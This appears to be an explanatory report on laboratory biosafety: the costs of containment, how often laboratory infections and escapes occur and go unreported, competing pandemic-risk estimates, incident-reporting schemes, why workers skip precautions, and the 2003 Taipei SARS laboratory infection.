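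A laboratory that considers only its own costs and benefits will turn down some precautions whose benefit to everyone else well exceeds their cost, even if its managers estimate the risk correctly. The laboratory's interests differ most from the public's when a microbe spreads between people. If a microbe can harm only the person handling it, the laboratory and its staff bear more of the loss, so the two sets of interests are closer.

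In this model, stricter rules can also raise the risk of an escape. If the stricter level only halved the chance per hour, the longer project would have a 0.000125 chance of an escape, which is higher than at the less strict level. A precaution that makes people clumsy or tired could have this effect. Time spent on forms or waiting for clearance costs money but does not expose anyone to the microbe.

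The answer also depends heavily on the accident rate, which is hard to establish from real laboratories. If both hourly chances in the example were ten times smaller, the stricter level would save society $75,000 and no longer justify its $200,000 cost. But a pandemic could cost far more than $10 billion.

### When delay costs lives

The extra $200,000 does not include the harm from getting results later. For most research that harm is small, but in an epidemic it can outweigh everything else. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new drug would save 50 lives a day and that stricter containment delays it by 30 days. If the drug works, 1,500 people die because of the delay. If only one candidate in ten works, the average is still 150 deaths for each candidate delayed.

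This holds only if the laboratory work determines when the drug is ready. If the drug also needs a year of clinical trials that can begin before the laboratory work ends, an extra month in the laboratory may not delay it. An epidemic also reduces the benefit of stricter containment, because one more infection from a laboratory adds little when the virus is already infecting thousands of people a day in the same city. This does not apply to a strain that scientists have altered or one that no longer circulates, since its escape could start a new outbreak.

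The rules allow for urgent work. Besides the BSL-2 testing that CDC allowed in 2020 and the expedited review in the July 2026 policy, the select agent law lets the health secretary grant a laboratory a 30-day exemption, renewable once for another 30 days, if the exemption is needed to respond to a public health emergency.

These provisions shorten the paperwork, but they can't produce a BSL-3 room or a trained technician. According to Flad Architects, many organisations closed BSL-3 rooms in the years before the COVID-19 pandemic and then found that they needed them. Without spare rooms, an organisation may be unable to study the next outbreak, but it has to pay to run them even if they are never needed. The public gets most of the benefit of a spare laboratory while the owner pays for it, as with the precaution in the model, so institutions will probably keep fewer than society needs unless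 governments help fund them.

Using the rooms for other work between outbreaks can reduce the expense. A laboratory leader at an academic medical centre told Tradeline in 2020 that such a centre could run a clinical testing laboratory, expand it in an outbreak, and do other medical research the rest of the time.

### Ways to reduce the cost

The cheapest option is often to avoid working with the dangerous microbe. By the end of 2017, regulators had excluded 50 weakened strains and ten modified toxins from the select agent rules. Scientists who do not need the fully virulent form can use one of these without registering or paying for select agent security. They may still need containment, because an excluded strain is not necessarily harmless.

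Stand-in viruses, such as the pseudoviruses described earlier, can replace a BSL-4 virus in some antibody tests and drug screens. Shurtleff and colleagues found few other substitutes for experiments with live virus, and staff still have to care for infected animals in person. But they can do much of the surrounding work outside the BSL-4 laboratory. They can grow uninfected cells and label tubes at BSL-2 beforehand, and they can analyse genetic material once they have inactivated the virus.

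Moving samples out saves time only if the inactivation works. Testing a new method can take up to a month, and Shurtleff and colleagues say laboratories must do the test three times. In 2015, Defense Department laboratories were found to have shipped anthrax samples that they had not fully inactivated. Two years later, the select agent programme began to require laboratories to validate their methods themselves. According to Berger and colleagues, laboratories in practice had to repeat their validation experiments to have the right records. This extra work offset part of what they saved by using inactivated samples.

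Governments can also save money by reserving the strictest rules for the most dangerous microbes, but only if they relax the rules for the others. The National Research Council recommended grading the rules for select agents in 2009, because regulating more than 80 agents under the same rules took attention away from the most dangerous ones. The US government created a top tier in 2012, but the changes that Berger and colleagues describe mostly added requirements for that tier, including a third physical barrier and continuing checks on staff.

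Sharing a facility spreads the cost of the building over many projects, so a scientist who could never pay for a building can still afford a short experiment. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Pricing* lists modest fees for a shared BSL-3 laboratory: $1,050 to start a project, $525 a month for a room of about 160 square feet, and $10.50 each time a person enters. If three people went in once every working day for six months, the total would be about $8,200, plus charges for sterilising waste. New York Medical College charges $550 for an eight-hour day, according to its page *Biosafety Level-3 Laboratory (BSL-3)*.

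Security rules make select agent laboratories harder to share. Berger and colleagues report that most institutions make visiting scientists join the host's clearance programme even if they already belong to one at home. Several institutions had cut back or ended their visitor schemes because of the expense. A clearance that moved with the scientist would make shared laboratories more useful, but the host would have to trust the home institution's monitoring of someone the host hardly knows.

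Automation can reduce the hours people spend near the microbe. Robotic dispensers can fill trays of small samples, which is awkward to do in thick gloves, and a camera on the microscope lets the worker view the image on a screen. But the machines need bench space, and BSL-4 laboratories have very little. When a machine breaks, staff must decontaminate it in an airlock before an engineer can repair it outside.

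### More experiments with AI

Automation reduces the human time each experiment needs, but it may also lead scientists to run many more experiments. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, argues that AI will probably increase the volume and speed of biological work and the number of people attempting it. GovAI expects most of this work to be beneficial, but warns that it may create more opportunities for accidents.

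In the model above, if laboratories run ten times as many experiments and the chance of an escape from each stays the same, the expected number of escapes also rises tenfold. A technician works about 2,000 hours a year, while a robot could run for more than 8,000. The chance per experiment might fall, because a robot does not get tired or prick itself with a needle. But a robot may also break down at night, when nobody is there to notice a leak.

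A team can connect new software to its robots in much less time than it takes to build a BSL-3 containment laboratory or train and clear the staff. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, said in 2026 that AI capabilities in biology were still developing faster than governance. It expected AI agents to become more closely integrated with laboratory systems in the coming months.

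These are forecasts, and neither organisation gives a count of extra accidents caused by AI. The most dangerous work may also grow more slowly, because a scientist with a better computer model still needs one of the few places in a BSL-4 laboratory. Better predictions might also let her skip experiments that would have failed. The shortage of places protects the public less if people respond by doing risky work at a lower biosafety level or in laboratories that nobody inspects.

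GovAI is particularly concerned about hobbyists, new companies and poorly funded laboratories that mean no harm but have little safety expertise. It proposes that AI developers require evidence of good biosafety before giving anyone access to models with high-risk biological capabilities. This requirement could cover private laboratories outside the federal rules, but it would not work for models that anyone can download.

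GovAI also wants containment standards for self-driving laboratories, in which software chooses experiments, robots carry them out, and the results determine what the software tries next. The standards would include conditions under which the system must stop until a person reviews the work. Each stop would reduce the speed that made the laboratory worth building, so its owner would have an incentive to set loose conditions, just as the laboratory in the model had an incentive to choose the cheaper level.

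## How often containment fails and how much goes unreported

The value of a precaution depends on how many laboratory accidents it prevents, but nobody has a reliable figure for how often they happen. The existing counts also cover different events: exposures (contact with a microbe that might infect someone), infections, and escapes. Most recorded exposures do not lead to an infection, and most infected workers do not infect anyone else. Escapes are rarer but can harm many more people.

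The best-known historical count, by Pike and Sulkin, had reached 3,921 laboratory-acquired infections when Pike published a summary in 1976. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) covers more recent years, using scientific papers, online reports and biosafety databases. Some governments also require laboratories to report incidents. The Federal Select Agent Program publishes yearly figures for the United States, and *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) analyses the Canadian reports.

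| Count | Result | Denominator | Missing from the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pike, published 1976 | 3,921 infections | None | Cases that laboratories did not disclose, and infections without symptoms that nobody tested for |
| Blacksell and colleagues, 2000–2021 | 309 infections with 8 deaths, and 16 escapes | None | Incidents that nobody published, or published only in languages other than English, Chinese and German |
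| Federal Select Agent Program, 2024 | 273 releases, 231 of which exposed someone. No illnesses | 230 registered organisations and 8,902 people with access, but most reports came from unregistered laboratories | Accidents with microbes that are not on the list |
| Tran and colleagues, 2024 | 71 incidents that exposed 132 people. One confirmed and two suspected infections | 1,052 licences | Accidents with Risk Group 1 microbes or unprocessed patient samples, and accidents at exempt facilities |

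Canadian laboratories can report the excluded incidents voluntarily, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Voluntary Incident Reporting*. The 2024 figures for the select agent programme were the latest in July 2026, according to CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports*.

### Infections and escapes in published reports

In 1951 Sulkin and Pike surveyed about 5,000 American laboratories and found 1,342 infections and 39 deaths. Pike's later total also included published cases and cases colleagues reported to him privately. That total has no denominator, such as the number of laboratory workers, so it can't be used to tell whether the work was dangerous or fairly safe.

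For a few outbreaks, we know what share of the staff was infected. In 1940, 15 of the 153 people working in one NIH building developed pneumonia from Q fever within 54 days, according to *Assessing the evidence for effective biosafety risk management in Coxiella burnetii research*. Q fever is a bacterial disease that people usually catch from livestock. But people remember this building because so many of its staff fell ill, so we can't use its infection rate to estimate the rate in an ordinary building. Surveys that cover every laboratory in a group avoid this problem. In one survey covering 2002 to 2004, a third of the clinical laboratories had at least one infection, according to *Improved Biosafety and Biosecurity Measures and/or Strategies to Tackle Laboratory-Acquired Infections*.

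The recent review's count depends heavily on which outbreaks someone investigated. One type of *Salmonella* caused half of the 309 infections that Blacksell and colleagues found, and 109 of these came from a single outbreak, which CDC traced to teaching and clinical laboratories across 38 US states. The United States accounts for 238 of the 309 infections and Africa for five, all in South Africa. That gap probably overstates any difference in risk, because more people work in American laboratories and American health officials are more likely to investigate an infection and publish what they find.

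Four of the 16 escapes stayed inside the laboratory, so only 12 were escapes in the usual sense. The review records human infections for only five of those 12. One of the five, at a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, that had used expired disinfectant, infected 10,528 people, none of whom are among the 309. The other four infected about 20 people in total. When one event accounts for nearly all the harm, the average over two decades is a poor guide to the next two decades, and a country with no serious escapes so far may have been lucky.

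*Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), a later review by some of the same researchers, found 712 infections between 2000 and 2024, more than twice as many as the earlier review. The three extra years probably explain only part of the increase. The new review also drew on 250 reports instead of 94, so much of the difference may come from how the team searched and which reports it accepted. This suggests that reviews can easily miss even published infections.

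These counts can't easily show whether laboratories have become safer. Blacksell and colleagues noted that infections seem less frequent than in Pike's time, but warned that the published cases could be "the tip of the iceberg". For example, Sulkin and Pike knew of 104 laboratory cases of Q fever in the United States before 1951, while a catalogue covering 2001 to 2021 lists none. Better equipment is a likely reason, but fewer people may now work with the bacterium, and hospitals may no longer think a single case is worth publishing.

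### What laboratories report to governments

The select agent programme uses "release" for any event that exposes a worker or lets an agent out of its primary barrier, such as a spill outside a biosafety cabinet, even if the agent never leaves the laboratory. None of the 273 releases reported in 2024 reached the community. Registered laboratories filed 83 of the reports. The other 190 came from unregistered laboratories, mostly hospital and diagnostic ones that discovered too late what was in a sample. Of the 945 people who received medical monitoring or treatment afterwards, 876 were connected to releases at unregistered laboratories. Most known exposures therefore happen outside the laboratories that the strictest US rules cover.

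None of the 945 people became ill, but zero cases in a group of that size is consistent with a risk of up to about 0.3% per person. Some of them received antibiotics or other preventive treatment, so the risk without treatment could be higher.

The programme also states that no laboratory worker has died from work with select agents in a regulated laboratory since 2003. This leaves out an American researcher who died in 2009 after catching plague in the laboratory, because he had been working with a weakened strain that regulators had excluded from the rules.

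Reports to the programme have become much more common. The US health and agriculture departments (HHS and USDA) told Congress they had received 83 reports of theft, loss or release between February 2003 and the end of 2006. Laboratories filed 639 release reports from 2004 to 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. At least 556 of those must have been filed from 2007 to 2010, or about 140 a year, compared with about 20 a year before. By 2015 there were 233 potential releases a year, according to Metro US's *First ever biosafety report details 199 mishaps with toxic agents*.

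Accidents are unlikely to have become seven times as frequent so quickly. More likely, laboratories began to report more of them, perhaps because CDC had suspended all select agent work at Texas A&M University in 2007 after the university failed to report an infection. The 639 reports included 11 infections, with no deaths and no spread to other people.

In Canadian laboratories, 36 of the 1,058 people exposed to pathogens or toxins from 2016 to 2024, or 3.4%, had an infection, according to *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* (Tran, Abalos and colleagues, 2026). This count includes suspected infections and people whose only sign of infection was a blood test result. The rate is lower when only confirmed infections are counted. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) found nine among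 668 exposed people, or 1.3%.

The routes of infection suggest that laboratories miss many exposures. Staff recorded 663 people who might have inhaled a microbe, of whom six were infected, and only 12 who might have swallowed one, of whom seven were infected. Differences in reporting probably explain this gap, since swallowing a microbe is unlikely to be so much more dangerous than inhaling one. People probably report a possible inhalation when they realise that someone has opened a dangerous culture on the bench, but nobody notices a contaminated finger touching a lip until the person falls ill. Investigators could not find the route for 11 of the 36 infected people.

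### Why the counts do not give a rate

An accident rate is the number of accidents divided by the amount of work done. The best measure of work would be hours spent handling the microbe, as in the cost model above, but almost nobody records them. Canada divides by licences, so a company that opens its freezer twice a year counts as much as a hospital laboratory that handles cultures all day. This may be why private companies, which hold about half of Canada's licences, reported 11.5 exposure incidents per 1,000 licences in 2024, while universities reported 108.6 and hospitals 156.6. Companies may also be safer, or less willing to report. Tran and colleagues don't know how many people work at each facility, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

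Reporting duties also differ between countries. A Canadian university must report an exposure to *Salmonella*, which is in Risk Group 2. An American university does not have to report the same accident to the select agent programme, because *Salmonella* is not on the programme's list, and it has to tell NIH only if the work involved genetic engineering. Differences between the two countries' official figures would therefore mostly reflect differences in their laws. Raw counts can also overstate the number of exposures. Canadian laboratories reported 928 events from 2016 to 2022, of which only 361 were confirmed exposures (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024, *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*).

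Even laboratory staff who report every exposure they know of will miss the ones nobody noticed. Many infections cause no symptoms, or a fever that the worker assumes she caught from her children. During an epidemic it is especially hard to tell whether she caught the disease at work. Regular blood tests could find some of these infections, but few laboratories test everyone, and Blacksell and colleagues left studies based on such testing out of their review.

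Laboratories that report more of their incidents also look more dangerous. Suppose one laboratory has ten exposures in a year and reports nine, while another has 20 and reports five. The second has twice as many exposures but looks safer in the official figures. The same problem affects trends. Canada's reported rate rose from 38.2 incidents per 1,000 licences in 2022 to 67.5 in 2024. Tran and colleagues suggest that it rose because laboratories returned to normal work after the pandemic, and because the agency's webinars, courses and inspections made staff more familiar with reporting. Some of the increase may therefore reflect better reporting rather than more incidents.

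No one has a good estimate of how much goes unreported, and Tran and colleagues say the scale in Canada cannot be estimated. The closest evidence comes from hospitals, where researchers can ask staff in confidence whether they have had accidents and whether they reported them. In 2007 Martin Makary and colleagues published a survey of 699 surgeons in training at 17 American medical centres. About half of those who had pricked themselves with a needle had not reported the most recent injury, and the most common reason was lack of time. If laboratory workers behaved the same way, the true number of needle sticks would be about double the official one. But surgeons work under different pressures, and a survey can only count accidents that people noticed and remember.

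### Two estimates of the risk of a pandemic

These gaps matter most for research that might start a pandemic. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, who ran a centre for health security, estimated the risk of research that makes deadly influenza viruses easier to transmit. They multiplied three quantities:

expected deaths per laboratory-year = chance of an infection × chance that it spreads widely × deaths if it does

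They estimated the chance of a laboratory infection from US select agent reports for 2004 to 2010, which recorded four infections in BSL-3 laboratories over fewer than 2,044 laboratory-years, or at least 0.2% per laboratory per year. For the chance that an infection would start a pandemic, they used a range of 5% to 60% from simulations of influenza outbreaks. Multiplying the two gave a chance of roughly 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 that a laboratory would start a pandemic in a given year.

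For the third, they assumed that the virus would infect 24% to 38% of the world's population, as past influenza pandemics had, and kill between 1% and 60% of those infected. Such a pandemic would kill between about 20 million people and well over a billion. They estimated between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. This is an average across laboratory-years, nearly all with no deaths and a very few with an enormous number.

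The first number is based on only four infections, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.5% through chance alone. Unreported infections would raise it. Lipsitch and Inglesby also looked at NIH's own BSL-3 laboratories, where staff had three infections in 634,500 hours of work. This is about 1% per full-time worker per year, so the risk for a laboratory with more than one such worker would be higher.

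Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the two bird flu projects, replied in 2015 that the four infections were not with viruses and had not happened in laboratories like his. His staff were vaccinated against H5N1, wore respirators, and worked with infected ferrets inside sealed, ventilated enclosures. The hospital had antiviral drugs and a quarantine plan ready for anyone exposed. After allowing for these precautions, he concluded that an infection from his laboratory would spread to other people less than once in 33 billion years.

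The two estimates differ by a factor of between about 3 million and 33 million. Fouchier was right that an average BSL-3 laboratory is a poor model for his, but the choice of starting rate explains only a small part of the gap. Most of it comes from how he combined the precautions. He assumed that each one cut the risk by a large factor and multiplied the factors together, which is valid only if the precautions fail independently. Seven independent precautions that each cut the risk tenfold would together cut it by a factor of ten million. Lipsitch and Inglesby objected to this assumption in their published response.

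One mistake can defeat several precautions at once. For example, antiviral drugs and quarantine both depend on someone noticing the exposure. In the Canadian data for 2016 to 2024, only 11% of the people who got infected received preventive treatment within a week, compared with 30% of those who did not get infected. Some of this difference may be because the treatment worked, but it also fits cases in which nobody knew about the exposure.

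A mix-up can defeat nearly all of these safeguards, because workers who think they have a mild virus have no reason to use the precautions for a deadly one. In 2014 a CDC laboratory found that it had sent out a mild influenza virus contaminated with H5N1. If the chance of such a mistake starting an outbreak were only one in a million each year, that risk alone would be 33,000 times Fouchier's figure for all accidents combined.

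Fouchier's estimate is therefore much too low to believe, although his laboratory may well have been far safer than average. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is more credible as a rough guide to ordinary BSL-3 laboratories, but its upper end depends on a virus keeping most of its ability to kill people after it becomes able to spread between them. Fouchier's team found that ferrets that caught its virus through the air did not die of it, but nobody knows how the virus would behave in people.

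### The Gryphon study and human error

During the funding pause that began in 2014, NIH hired a consulting company, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits of this research. For its final report, published in 2016, the company's analysts modelled how a spill or a torn glove could lead to an infection and then to an outbreak. They found failure rates for some equipment but hardly any data on how often people make mistakes in biological laboratories, so they had to use error rates from other industries.

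The analysts concluded that too little was known about human error to predict reliably how often accidents would infect laboratory workers. They therefore focused on relative risk, comparing altered viruses with natural ones that laboratories already handle. If an accident is equally likely with both viruses but the altered one is ten times as likely to cause an outbreak, the altered virus is ten times as risky, whatever the accident rate. Analysts can therefore identify the most dangerous experiments without knowing that rate.

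A relative estimate can't show whether the risk is acceptable. Ten times a tiny risk may still be tiny, and officials need the absolute number to compare an experiment's risk with its benefits or with the price of a better laboratory. Data are also missing on human error, the most important cause of accidents. Blacksell and colleagues attributed 69% of infections to errors in procedure, and Canadian laboratories cited human factors in 62% of exposure incidents in 2024. Researchers could collect much better data by watching people do routine tasks with harmless microbes and counting the mistakes, without waiting for anyone to fall ill.

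### Reporting to punish and reporting to learn

A regulator can use accident reports to identify rule-breakers or to learn what went wrong, but the first use discourages people from giving the information needed for the second. The select agent programme does both. It had suspended or revoked about ten registrations by 2016, according to Anderson-Samways and Acharya, although it did neither in 2024. It also tells the FBI about every reported loss, of which there were nine in 2024. One laboratory later recovered its material, and the other eight were record-keeping problems, such as samples that staff had used up or destroyed without updating the inventory. Someone who cannot find a listed vial therefore has to report what is probably a clerical error to an agency that investigates crimes.

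People can also report safety problems confidentially to the two departments' inspectors general, who investigate wrongdoing. The agriculture department's inspector general received one such report in 2024.

American aviation separated the two uses in the 1970s. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain because its crew had misunderstood a clearance to descend. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. They told their company, but the warning did not reach other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend a pilot's licence, set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to trust it, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports.

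NASA's analysts remove identifying details before they share what they learn from the reports. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, even if the regulator learns of the violation from someone else. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. NASA now receives about 100,000 reports a year.

A change in Danish aviation law comes closer to a before-and-after test. Until 2001, Danish air traffic controllers risked punishment if they reported their own mistakes. Parliament then passed a law that made reports confidential and protected people who filed them, but allowed penalties for failing to report. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, according to the country's air traffic control company.

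This is strong evidence that protection increases reporting, but weaker evidence that it prevents accidents. Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but aircraft, training and navigation have also improved. Laboratories could not use such a scheme to measure their accident rate, either. NASA warns that its reports cannot show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to file them. The reports are useful because they show how mistakes happen, early enough to warn others.

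A laboratory scheme would also face problems that aviation's does not. In 2024 only eight organisations in the select agent programme had approval for BSL-4 work, so removing the name from a report about an Ebola needle stick would do little to hide where it happened. An exposed worker also needs a doctor quickly, so someone has to know who she is. Analysts would have only a few hundred exposures a year to learn from, compared with aviation's 100,000 reports, unless laboratories also reported near misses, in which nobody was exposed. Confidentiality would also conflict with the NIH draft policy, which would require incident reports to be posted publicly.

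Punishment can still help if it is aimed at concealment, as it was under the Danish law. The rise in American reports after the suspension at Texas A&M suggests that laboratories report more when hiding an incident becomes riskier than disclosing it. Canada also makes reporting compulsory, but it asks for root causes and corrective actions and uses the answers to advise other laboratories. The median delay there between an exposure and the report fell from 16 days in 2016 to five in 2024. This is only modest evidence, because a laboratory that reports promptly may still leave things out. A better test would protect people who report incidents in some laboratories but not in others, then compare the reports from each group with confidential staff surveys.

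## Why laboratory workers skip precautions

Human error, the main cause of laboratory infections in the counts above, includes both slips and deliberate rule-breaking, and accident counts rarely separate the two. Dropping a tube is a slip that practice or a better rack might have prevented. But a worker who enters the lab without her respirator because she only needs a minute knows the rule and has decided not to follow it.

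Training mostly helps with slips. *Motivating Proactive Biorisk Management* (Greene, Palmer and Relman, 2023) reviews the research on scientists' attitudes to safety and finds that biosafety manuals concentrate on skills and offer little on why anyone would use those skills. It gives the example of a scientist working alone at the weekend, when almost nobody is likely to see her. Whether she wears her protective equipment depends on her own reasons for wearing it. Safety culture has many definitions, but roughly it means what people in an organisation do about safety when nobody is checking, and what they expect of each other.

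### Deadlines and hassle

Laboratory staff most often cite time and apathy when asked about barriers to better safety. Greene, Palmer and Relman cite annual surveys of safety staff and scientists at a US national conference. Almost half of each group chose "competing priorities", the most common answer. Apathy came second and "time and hassle factors" fourth. In other surveys, Schröder and colleagues found that time and hassle ranked highest, along with apathy. One scientist wrote that they would have ticked apathy three times if the form had allowed it.

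Schröder and colleagues also found that between 15% and 30% of laboratory scientists, depending on whether they worked in universities, industry or government, thought safety rules hurt their productivity or got in the way of discovery. Most scientists did not say this, so the bigger problem for them may be that something else is usually more urgent, rather than that the rules are intolerable.

These answers are limited evidence of why workers skip precautions. "Competing priorities" could mean a grant deadline or a sick child. The conference respondents also named obstacles to safety in general, not their own reasons for skipping precautions. Greene and colleagues cite evidence that people adjust their answers to workplace safety surveys to make a good impression, so apathy may be more common than reported.

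Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025) asked about careers directly in *Unmet Expectations*, a more recent survey of life scientists at one prestigious American university. They invited 347 people in early 2022 and received 183 responses. They discarded 56 from people who had rushed or failed an attention check, which left 127. Each person answered questions about only one kind of risk, so just 35 were asked about laboratory accidents. Nearly all the participants worked at BSL-2 plus or below, and none at BSL-4.

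Only seven participants thought that career pressures encouraged scientists to consider any of the risks, and most thought the pressures discouraged it. Yet they rated the burden of dealing with accident risks at about 2.5 on a five-point scale, which is mild to moderate. Even a small burden can put people off if nothing rewards them for accepting it, and scientists get jobs and grants for publishing results rather than for preventing accidents.

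Discomfort is harder to isolate because the surveys group it with hassle. A respirator is hot and makes it difficult to talk. A worker who takes off her bulky outer gloves to write a label immediately gets a legible one, while the gloves would have helped her only if something went wrong, which is rare. As in the cost model above, much of the benefit of some precautions also goes to people she will never meet.

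### Habituation

Workers also relax after a long time without an infection. As a hypothetical example, suppose a worker skips a precaution 400 times a year, and each omission has a 1 in 10,000 chance of infecting her. Her risk of infection is about 4% a year, which is high for any job, but she still has an 82% chance of going five years without being infected. By then, her experience will seem like strong evidence that the precaution is unnecessary.

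If a worker skips a precaution 2,000 times without incident, that is good evidence only that the risk is below about 1 in 700 each time. She can't tell from it whether the risk is 1 in 10,000 or zero. A thousand workers with the same habit would have about 40 infections a year, so someone with complete figures for the field would easily see the danger. But each worker sees mainly her own record and her colleagues', and the figures for the field are far from complete.

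Habituation is sometimes reasonable. Someone who has handled a harmless strain for ten years is right to be relaxed about it. But although experience helps workers judge the risk of common, minor accidents, it is a very bad guide to rare, serious ones.

The evidence on why laboratory workers skip precautions is mostly anecdotal. In an online discussion, one person described what their wife had seen while working with the COVID-19 virus at BSL-3. Her colleagues had completed a month of safety training and passed an exam, but they put off changing filters and batteries when their suits signalled that it was time, and stayed in the laboratory all night without proper sleep to finish experiments. Someone was also rumoured to have taken a mobile phone inside. The commenter thought that people grow overconfident when nothing bad has happened. The account is second-hand and at least one detail is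 wrong, because the positive-pressure suits the commenter described are used at BSL-4. The staff may have been wearing battery-powered respirator hoods, which some BSL-3 laboratories use.

There is better evidence that scientists feel safer than their injuries would suggest. In 2013 the journalist Richard Van Noorden reported in *Nature* on an international survey of about 2,400 scientists from many fields. About 86% considered their laboratories safe, although just under half had been injured at work, with injuries ranging from animal bites to inhaling chemicals. Most of these injuries were probably minor, and a person can reasonably call a workplace safe after a mouse bite. But people may also learn not to worry partly because their minor injuries heal.

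### Supervisors and silence

A junior researcher who sees her supervisor skip a precaution has good reasons to say nothing. She needs a reference from him, and his grant may pay her salary. She may also assume that he knows the microbe better and has judged the precaution unnecessary. If she copies him, the next student will see two people skipping it.

Scientists may also fail to find out what their colleagues think about safety. In the 2025 survey by Greene and colleagues, 71% of those asked about accidents at least slightly agreed that considering the risk of accidents was unofficially their responsibility. But when the team asked how often accidents came up at laboratory meetings, the most common answer was "never or almost never". When accidents are rarely discussed, scientists who care about safety can each conclude that the others don't.

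The same survey hints at a gap between ranks, though the numbers are tiny. Three of six faculty members considered accident risks at least as often as they thought a typical scientist should, compared with four of 19 students, postdoctoral researchers and staff. Faculty members also strongly agreed that considering the risks was part of their job description, while the others were less sure. Faculty members may therefore be the clearest about this responsibility even though they spend the least time at the bench, where students and postdoctoral researchers do much of the work.

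Some scientists leave safety to their institution's biosafety staff and overestimate how much those staff know and can influence. If a safety cabinet makes an odd noise, a student may assume somebody has already checked it, while the biosafety officer is relying on the student to report it.

In three studies that Greene, Palmer and Relman reviewed, between 25% and 38% of laboratory researchers said they had had an accident and not reported it. Some of these accidents were presumably trivial. But a report can stop the experiment, bring inspectors into a colleague's rooms, and give the person who files it a reputation for carelessness. How institutions treat reports therefore matters a great deal, as the experience of aviation suggests.

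### The Taipei infection of 2003

In December 2003, a Taiwanese military scientist caught SARS in his laboratory, five months after health officials had brought Taiwan's epidemic under control. Officials identified him only as Lieutenant Colonel Chan, aged 44. He worked at the Institute of Preventive Medicine in Taipei, in what was then Taiwan's only BSL-4 laboratory.

On December 6, the day before he was due to fly to Singapore, Chan was cleaning the laboratory when he found that a plastic bag of contaminated waste had torn and leaked. The fullest account of what he did next is in Demaneuf's *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, a review of SARS laboratory escapes written for DRASTIC, a group that investigates the origins of the COVID-19 virus. The review is a secondary source that draws on press reports and the findings of WHO investigators.

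The spill was inside a sealed cabinet. Chan should have filled the cabinet with hydrogen peroxide vapour, which takes several hours. Instead, he sprayed the spill with alcohol, waited ten minutes and wiped it up. He couldn't reach it with the cabinet's built-in gloves, so he opened the cabinet and put his head inside, wearing an ordinary mask, surgical gloves and no gown. Antony Della-Porta, the biosafety specialist who led WHO's investigation, called ten minutes of alcohol completely inadequate.

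Several of the causes described above were present that day. Chan was in a hurry to prepare for his trip, according to the head of Taiwan's disease control agency. He regularly worked 12- to 14-hour shifts, usually alone. "You can't blame him," said Chang Shang-tsun, an investigator. "His workload was very heavy." The equipment's built-in gloves were also too short for the job. Chang told the Associated Press that Chan had assumed the bag had been leaking for several days and probably believed the virus was no longer active. Inspectors later found traces of the virus on the handle of an alcohol spray bottle and on a light switch.

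Nobody was there to object. Chan had lost his access card and borrowed someone else's, so the laboratory had no record that he was inside.

He developed a fever on December 10, the day he came home. According to the Taiwanese health department's statement, reprinted in CDC's *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome (SARS) in Taiwan* (2003), his symptoms resembled flu at first, and he rested at home until he developed diarrhoea and went to hospital on December 16. His father, however, said on television that his son had known early on that he might have SARS, but had stayed at home because he did not want to cause a panic or disgrace Taiwan. He agreed to go to hospital only after his father threatened to kill himself.

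Demaneuf reports that soon after the trip, Chan told the university's clinic he had influenza. Nobody followed this up during the six days he was away from work, even though he worked with SARS and the laboratory should have been monitoring its staff for these symptoms. This shifts some of the blame away from Chan, but none of these accounts mentions him telling anyone about the spill before doctors diagnosed him.

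Nobody else became ill, although officials quarantined more than 100 people. The authorities temporarily closed the laboratory, stopped all work in Taiwan that involved growing the SARS virus, and barred Chan from applying for research project funding. Officials had some sympathy, and told reporters that they would not discuss his conduct until he had recovered (Taipei Times, 2003). But if he had feared that going to hospital would stop the work and shame him, he was right. Colleagues who saw this might well hesitate to report a fever.

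More training would probably not have changed Chan's decision. He had a doctorate in pathology and had been studying SARS since June. Training was a much bigger problem in Singapore, where a doctoral student had caught SARS in a BSL-3 laboratory three months earlier. The student had received 20 minutes of instruction and thought he was working only with West Nile virus, because nobody knew that the SARS virus had contaminated his samples.

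### Too many rules or too much discretion

Some people who work with microbes say that excessive rules make laboratories less safe, because workers who have to follow pointless rules stop taking the other rules seriously too. *The Biosafety Research Road Map*, a project by WHO, its animal health counterpart and the think tank Chatham House, warns that unnecessary measures can overburden, distract or demotivate staff. In the online discussion mentioned above, another commenter passed on complaints from biologists about rules such as washing their hands for a full 15 minutes after getting something on them. The biologists thought such rules were meant to protect the institution from blame.

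The argument is plausible because a new technician can't test each rule herself, so she judges the whole list partly by the rules she does understand. If three of those are obviously silly, she has some reason to doubt the rest. American institutions also apply the federal rules unevenly, depending on their money and expertise, according to *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure* (2026), a white paper based on national surveys, interviews and workshops. A scientist who changes universities may find that the new one doesn't require a precaution her old department insisted on, which makes both sets of rules look arbitrary.

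But this evidence consists of opinions and complaints. Showing that pointless rules lead workers to skip important ones would require finding that workers who face more pointless rules also skip more of the important ones. An institution could test this by dropping a few poorly supported requirements in a randomly chosen half of its laboratories and checking whether staff there became more careful about the remaining rules. There is no sign that anyone has done this.

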